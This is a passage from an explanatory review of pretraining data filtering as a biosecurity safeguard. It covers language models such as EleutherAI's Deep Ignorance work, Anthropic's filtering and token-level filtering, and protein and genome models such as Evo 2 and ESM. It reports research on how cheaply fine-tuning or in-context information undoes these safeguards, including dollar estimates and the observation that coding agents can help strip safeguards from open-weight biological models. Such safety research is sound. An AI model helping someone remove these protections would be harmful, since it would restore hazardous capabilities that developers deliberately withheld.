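O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public proxy test, to see what the models had learned. Experts wrote its 1,273 four-choice questions, which cover subjects such as virology, genetic methods and the history of biological weapons.

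The test has a serious flaw. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer choices. A high score could therefore mostly reflect an ability to spot which answer looks right, rather than knowledge of biology.

To deal with this, the researchers removed 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of the test that is harder to answer by guesswork, because the model never sees the four answers together. For each of 1,076 questions, they calculated how likely the model was to continue the question with each answer, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most likely one as its choice.

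A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so the gap remained.

### What the filtered models didn't know

| Model | Biology test, 868 questions | Biology test, answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
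|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models scored at about chance when they couldn't compare the answers. They still scored nine or ten points above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some of the shortcuts remained.

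General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam with 57 subjects, by 1.7 points. The weak filter lowered that score by almost nothing and raised the overall average, though nearly all of that rise came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

These results are encouraging for most users, but a virologist can learn little from them. O'Brien and colleagues also measured performance on high-school and college biology separately and found only minor effects, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with what they were trying to remove. Legitimate users in these fields probably lose the most, and the general scores would hardly reflect it.

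The models were also weak by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped training when the model trained on unfiltered data got just over half of the full biology test right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

### Resistant, but cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers, going through the collection twice. This came to about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. This was a demanding test of the filter because the exam questions drew on the same papers.

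The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. One of these, circuit breaking, also failed quickly in these tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to break it, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

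This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but 10,000 steps is not much work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. It puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. Training one of the models in the first place took more than 15,000 chip-hours.

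Filtering is tamper-resistant compared with earlier defences, since it withstands more than ten times as much training. It is still cheap to undo, because those defences were so fragile that even ten times as much training costs less than a pair of shoes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

The $50 attack did not fully restore the lost knowledge. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the research, the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one after the attack. Full recovery might take a longer run, but at the same rates a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

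The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the main obstacle. The research papers and the proxy test together cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover fairly harmless material. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. EleutherAI hopes that filtering will stop people who lack such data, but does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. That hope is reasonable for most individuals, but not for a well-funded team.

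The amount of training needed to recover filtered knowledge also depends on how recovery is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. That is around 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two studies tested different models and subjects and measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning many of the facts it would need for an exam.

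Glarou and Jaggi also made filtering harder to undo by adding, after every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering twentyfold, from about 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is still a small amount of text. The model did slightly worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

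In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the filtered models and argue that their resistance to tampering may not come from their missing knowledge.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A user may be able to get around the filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract a question was based on.

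This is unsurprising, since the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. The test mostly measures reading comprehension, which filtering out biology leaves intact. Real work would be harder because someone would have to find the right documents and combine their information, though a model with a search tool can do some of that itself.

In 2025, the researchers replied to this objection that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a chatbot that only summarises web pages, but it is much weaker for a model that can plan a project, work through hundreds of papers and correct its own mistakes, because the user gains skill and labour as well as information.

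Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since withdrawn the reply, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that it relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. O'Brien can already program but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. O'Brien now worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and thinks it should have put more emphasis on how attackers could get around filtering.

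### Circuit breaking and false facts

Circuit breaking, which Yunis and colleagues used to keep a model to its permitted tasks, offers some protection against in-context information. Here the researchers used it to train the model to scramble its internal values when it processes text from the forget domain.

Circuit breaking disrupts how the model handles the subject, so it still works when the facts are in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also held up better than either defence alone against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal numerical values.

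But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more useful for closed-weight models, whose users usually can't change the weights. Circuit breaking would also make the model less helpful to a vaccine researcher who pasted in a virology paper, so a developer could instead leave it out and supply the removed documents only to users it trusts.

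O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false facts, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text drastically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

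The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions but otherwise gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also suspect the errors never added up to a consistent set of false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each paper separately.

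Filtering doesn't seem to work well against bad behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and examples of harmful answers in the prompt misled it more easily. They suggest that specialised facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text.

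### Anthropic's 33%

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtering covered information about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

The researchers first compared several classifiers on documents that Claude had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1, but using it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned like the constitutional classifiers that check Claude's conversations, scored 0.94.

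The researchers then ran the small classifier on everything and used Sonnet as a second check. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues think the invented documents may have been too different from real ones. A developer can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out what the filter does.

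Using the small classifier alone worked better. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Anthropic reported the drop in accuracy as a 33% reduction, although the score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of its original value.

The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

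share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Measuring the effect against that advantage is sensible because even a perfect filter could not be expected to lower the score by more than 8.7 points. But with such a small starting advantage, small errors matter a lot. Each score had a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

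The same calculation gives larger cuts for the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance*:

| Experiment and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Cut in score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, weapons questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all biology questions | 52.79% | 41.16% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, guessable questions removed | 42.97% | 33.99% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers scored separately | 36.34% | 26.77% | 84% |

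The two teams used different models, data and questions, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The other three rows describe the same filter, and its measured effect doubles across them as the answers become harder to guess. Chen and colleagues took their questions from the same family of tests and did not report removing the guessable ones, so their filter may have removed more knowledge than the 33% suggests.

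However, Anthropic's unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that someone could get on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer. Chen and colleagues also did not test how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or in-context information would restore, leaving that to later work.

### Can a stronger model work out what is missing?

Anthropic later became more doubtful about filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained on X why Anthropic had not chosen filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect. Broader filters had mixed results, and Wei expected that an effective one would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models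 do more of their own research with tools.

Wei gave no scores, model sizes or details of the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had tested a precise filter on a capable model or was partly extrapolating. The conclusion also reflects Anthropic's situation, since it can rely on its classifiers instead. For a developer of open-weight models, even a modest filter may be worth having.

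In a later article on a different training method, Anthropic wrote that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

A commenter on O'Brien's forum summary of *Deep Ignorance* made a stronger version of this argument. A model that knows enough general science might rebuild the missing knowledge from first principles. The developer could prevent this only by removing the general science too or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work.

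Whether a model can work out knowledge removed from its training data depends on the kind of knowledge. A capable model may well derive a general method from the principles behind it. It is much less likely to deduce the result of a particular experiment, such as which mutation appeared in a laboratory animal, because researchers had to observe that. Many steps in laboratory work depend on such observed details, so the filter would slow a strong model down without stopping it completely.

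In the experiments published so far, filtering has affected larger models more than smaller ones. It should affect them less if larger models could easily infer what a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that removing viral proteins hurt the larger ones more. They cite two studies of language models that found the same trend. One used models of up to 5 billion parameters. The other, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed single words and word fragments as well as whole documents.

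But the filtered models also improved, and the gap grew because the unfiltered ones improved faster. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, increasing model size helped the filtered protein models about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. The filtered models had evidently learned something about viruses from other proteins.

These experiments also use models far smaller than the ones that worried Wei, and they mostly measure recall and prediction. A model that can reason about a problem for hours might recover much more. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models become more capable, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts.

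## Removing medical knowledge at the level of single words

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents can't separate the subjects within them. A report on a war may include a paragraph about a disease, and a medical article may spend pages on history or statistics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a finer method that filters single tokens, which are words or parts of words.

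They removed medical knowledge and tried to keep knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their forget domain included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics. Biology was the hardest part of the retain domain to protect because it overlaps most with medicine.

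Only about 23% of documents in the corpus of educational web pages had no medical tokens. A document filter flagged 18% of all documents, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Removing those documents would therefore discard about as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave scattered medical passages in the rest.

A model can learn a surprising amount from scattered passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, and found that token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability.

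### Ignoring a word or hiding it

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Token filtering can change this process in two ways. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the model's input, but the algorithm ignores errors in predicting them. Removal also ignores those errors, and it replaces each medical token with a blank marker so that the model never reads it.

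Suppose a sentence in the corpus is "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch." With masking, the model learns to predict "went to lunch" from text that includes the catheter, but it isn't trained to predict the medical phrase. With removal, the text has a gap where the phrase was. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from the surrounding words. Removal prevents more of this learning but makes the text harder to follow.

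### How the labels were made

Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal values into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One Claude model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

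The researchers labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then labelled any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This let them label a whole phrase about inserting a catheter, not only the word "catheter".

Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. They built it on a model with 224 million parameters, and it scored 0.89 out of 1 on web pages. A classifier built on a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81.

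When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. But the labels don't have to be fine-grained. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens, which would help a developer who has dangerous documents but no way to mark the dangerous words in them.

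### A slowdown of 7,000 times

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical text. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same error

For the largest model with token removal, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model trained for one hour on the same chips would predict medical text about as well. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold, so an unfiltered model would need about 233 hours to match a filtered model trained for 7,000 hours.

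The slowdown can also be expressed in terms of model size. The researchers trained larger models on more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 22 million. For document filtering, the matching unfiltered model would have about 330 million. The smallest model in the main comparison had 61 million parameters, so the exact figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend below that size.

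Such large ratios can also come from moderate differences in error, because error falls slowly as compute grows. As an illustration, if error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56% higher error, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher error. The ratio also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to do. Someone who has the finished model can fine-tune it on medical text, which takes far less work than training a new one.

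### Exam scores and free answers

Prediction error is a somewhat unfair test of token filtering, because filtering directly changes how a model learns to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned their largest models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them exams in that format. The exams couldn't show the effect of filtering on smaller models, which did too badly even without it.

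The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On the US exam and a third set of medical questions, token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The models with token filtering scored three or four times lower than the unfiltered model for relevance and coherence, and 10 or 20 times lower for correctness. The paper's text and one of its captions give different figures. One model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat.

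The model with document filtering made mistakes that a patient might believe. For example, it described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare condition in which the pancreas produces too little insulin. Filtering can therefore lead a model to give confident false answers to questions that a developer would want it to decline.

### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know?

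Earlier work on toxic text suggests that a model needs to know a subject to handle it well. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The model that recognised it best was trained on a corpus stripped of its least toxic documents.

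In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers deliberately added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content, to a clean corpus. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters and then tried several ways to make them less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal values away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. These are the toxicity scores on one test, where 100 is the most toxic:

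| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% of text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. Adding more 4chan text beyond 10% made steering less effective.

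Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

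These results are compatible because the tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it has rarely or never seen. Toxic text often uses familiar words, so to recognize it, a model has to have learned how people use those words to insult or threaten someone. The need for medical words to be unfamiliar may also explain why removal worked better than masking, since a model trained with masking was exposed to them throughout training.

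Rathi and Radford tested this explanation with simple classifiers that used the models' internal values. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But in a small filtered model, they were worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

A developer could therefore train a filtered model to decline medical questions as a group, but would have trouble getting it to answer questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease. To keep one of these subjects available, the developer would have to leave it in the training data. The refusal test used ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how well the refusals would withstand jailbreaks.

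### Training the medical knowledge back in

Rathi and Radford tested how well the filtering would hold against an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random-looking internal values when it reads text from the domain it is meant to forget.

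For the largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing removal took 13 times as many. RMU had looked stronger before the attack because it made the model much worse at predicting medical text, but most of that effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

Filtering also has to start early. In smaller models, leaving the corpus unfiltered for the first 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown.

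DETER (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) also suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. It removes the most medical 20% of the corpus and uses the most medical 5% for suppression steps, which reverse the usual training goal. These steps add about 2% to the computing needed for training.

The algorithm normally uses a running record of past adjustments to calculate the next one. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for learning and suppression. When learning and suppression shared a record, the damage to the model's knowledge of biology was far greater, and the model was no harder to retrain.

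The table shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to undo each method. In this comparison, RMU was applied to a model already trained on filtered documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
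| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from a factor of three in the smallest model to more than 20 in the largest. In the largest model, it also damaged knowledge of biology less than token removal did. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 17 novels.

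The advantage was also smaller on medical questions than on medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER and token removal ended up about equally good at preventing correct answers, and both still did better than document filtering. DETER may therefore delay the recovery of medical language more than the recovery of medical facts.

In this study, token removal was only about twice as hard to undo as document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as hard in Rathi and Radford's. The earlier study used a larger model and a different classifier, so it isn't clear which figure a developer should expect.

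### What happens as models grow

Filtering hurts larger models more, but mainly on the removed subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on other subjects stayed small up to 5 billion parameters.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Marosi and Antal (2026) studied this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using models that learned chess from records of games. They used a form of loss masking to stop some models from learning how to reply when the king is in check.

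One such model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. But among the legal replies, the one it ranked highest matched the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance. The model had learned a lot about good replies from the rest of the games, and mainly lacked the rule that it had to deal with the check.

Marosi and Antal describe the effect of withholding examples with a formula. If a model learns from a share f of a skill's examples, then

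odds of a correct answer = (f + τ) / (1 + τ) × odds for a fully trained model

τ measures how much the rest of the training data contributes relative to the skill's own examples. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.014 later. A model with none of the examples (f = 0) therefore had about 13% of a fully trained model's odds early on and about 1.4% later. The model without the examples was still improving, but more slowly.

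Meanwhile, the skill became easier to add. In the chess models that had progressed furthest, adding it, including the steps to restart training, took at most 7.5% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch. Marosi and Antal argue that this explains both of Rathi and Radford's trends with model size. Larger filtered models fell further behind on medicine, but they needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up, always less than 0.2%. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share increased with size in protein models.

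Filtering was still harder to reverse than unlearning. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then unlearned it.

The largest test used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus that kept only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. When trained further on the full corpus, it closed half of that gap using 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

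These models are still small, and neither Rust nor medicine closely resembles weapons knowledge. Medicine is a huge subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so a classifier has plenty to learn from and can miss some passages without revealing much. But dangerous knowledge may depend on a few details in otherwise ordinary scientific text. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that a search tool finds. If so, filtering could become less effective again once models pass a certain size.

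The classifier looked for text about medicine, which isn't necessarily the text that teaches a model medical skill. A passage on statistics or laboratory technique might help a model more than a list of symptoms, but the filter would leave that passage in.

The labels may also be harder to produce for the most advanced models. Rathi and Radford relied on models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use.

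## Leaving viruses out of protein and genome models

Biological sequences are much easier to label than text because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can use these records to exclude viral sequences from the training data without needing a classifier.

Protein models and genome models learn from protein and DNA sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. DNA has only four letters. During training, a model fills in hidden letters or predicts the next one. Evolution weeds out many sequences that don't work, so a model that learns which sequences are likely also learns something about which ones work. Scientists can then use it to estimate what a mutation will do or to design new sequences. Unlike GPT-Rosalind, most of these models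 can't discuss biology with a user.

Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, has up to 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the model was over 90% accurate at distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

Developers usually publish the weights of protein and genome models. Most of these models are smaller than the leading general models, so other laboratories can easily run and adapt them. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues released the weights, code and training data for the model described in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* so that other researchers could examine it and build on it. Biohub has since made newer protein models available to researchers everywhere.

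The web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, won't process certain viral proteins. Developers who publish their models' weights can't enforce such a rule, so some limit the training data instead.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Arc Institute's announcement said the exclusion covered "pathogens" that infect humans and other complex organisms, but the paper mentions only viruses, so the exclusion doesn't cover disease-causing bacteria.

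ESM3-open is the small, public version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, which kept the largest version closed. Its developers left sequences unique to viruses out of the training data. They also removed viral and non-viral sequences on the US list of select agents and toxins, the organisms and poisons that the government regulates as serious threats. According to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, they also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

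Brixi and colleagues wanted to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Their concern has some basis. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome models have produced working bacteriophages that differ substantially from natural ones.

The exclusion had the intended effect on Evo 2. The model's scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when Brixi and colleagues tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. But they warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

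### Five model sizes and four filters

Evo 2's developers didn't train a second, unfiltered version, so nobody could measure exactly what the filter had removed. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reported an experiment that compared filtered and unfiltered models. They used the design of ESM-2, an older open protein model, and trained versions with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They tested four filters on a corpus of almost 50 million protein sequences, and each broader filter removed everything that the narrower ones did.

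| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers trained an unfiltered model at every size. They used all four filters at the four smaller sizes but only the two broadest filters at the largest size.

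They then gave the models three tests. In the first, a model had to predict hidden amino acids, and the researchers calculated

error = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct amino acid)

where n is the number of amino acids tested in a protein and p is the probability that the model assigned to the right one. In the second, the model ranked mutations by how well the altered protein should work. The researchers compared its ranking with laboratory results, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last test was about shape. A protein folds up, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching, and the researchers checked how many of these contacts they could predict from the model's internal values.

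The table shows what removing all viruses did to performance on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in error on hidden amino acids | Change in mutation score | Change in correct contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
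| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

A rise of 0.173 means the typical probability of the correct amino acid fell by about 16%, since e^−0.173 is about 0.84. In the smallest model, this probability fell by less than 1%. The changes in mutation score were statistically significant only for the two largest models.

Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The error stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the mutation scores improved with size almost exactly as much as without filtering. The two largest models got slightly better at predicting contacts in these proteins.

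These figures may understate the effect of filtering on a fully trained model. The gap on viral proteins was still growing when the researchers stopped training, after less than a third as many steps as ESM-2's developers used. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

### Most of the effect was on one virus family

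Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, made up about 3% of the viral sequences removed and 18% of those in the test of hidden amino acids, but accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in error in the largest model.

The drop in mutation scores also varied between virus families. The score fell by 0.342 on the six tests of retrovirus proteins, but by 0.018 on the nine tests of proteins from influenza's family. The average drop was 0.124 across all 31 tests, and would be about 0.07 without the retrovirus tests. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the score had dropped only for the retrovirus family, since most other families had few tests.

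The likely reason is that the unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so their performance there could fall the furthest. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that ESM models represent viral proteins less well than proteins from cells, and that larger models improve unevenly across virus families.

The filter had less effect on the viruses that worry governments most than on other human-infecting viruses, which is a problem for a safeguard. In the 650-million-parameter model, the error rose by 0.361 for proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official biosecurity control lists, but by 0.070 for listed viruses other than influenza A and by 0.008 for influenza A. A developer who saw only the average could easily overestimate the filter's effect on dangerous viruses.

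The results were more encouraging on narrow filters, which had much of the effect of broad ones. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the error by only 0.161. The narrow filter also had little effect on the model's performance on virus families that remained in the training data, so a developer could probably keep the model useful for research on plant viruses or bacteriophages.

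### Undoing the filter for $80

Maiwald and colleagues then trained filtered models further on the viral proteins they had withheld. The models' average performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered models at every size, both for hidden amino acids and for mutations. The most expensive case, predicting hidden amino acids with the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

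That is very little compared with the cost of training the model in the first place. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

At the same prices, this would cost about $19,000, so undoing the filter costs at most about 0.4% as much. The repaired model did slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than its gain on viral ones.

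The cost of undoing the filter rises with model size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $14 at 650 million. If it kept rising at the rate seen between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, it would reach very roughly $3,000 to $14,000 for a model with 100 billion. Nobody has tested this, but a small organisation could afford even the higher figure.

The $80 covers only computing, not salaries, failed attempts, or the work of finding and preparing suitable data. Data is a minor obstacle for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, unlike the text an attacker would need to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

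Skill is probably a bigger obstacle, because someone has to know how to train a protein model and recognise when the training has gone wrong. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows down or deters attackers but does not block them. It also argues that general language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. How well filtering protects a protein model may therefore depend partly on whether other companies' chatbots refuse to help undo the filtering.

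Maiwald and colleagues scored predictions about proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert such scores into a level of biological risk. Someone with a model whose score had been restored would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials to cause an outbreak.

### The same question for Evo 2

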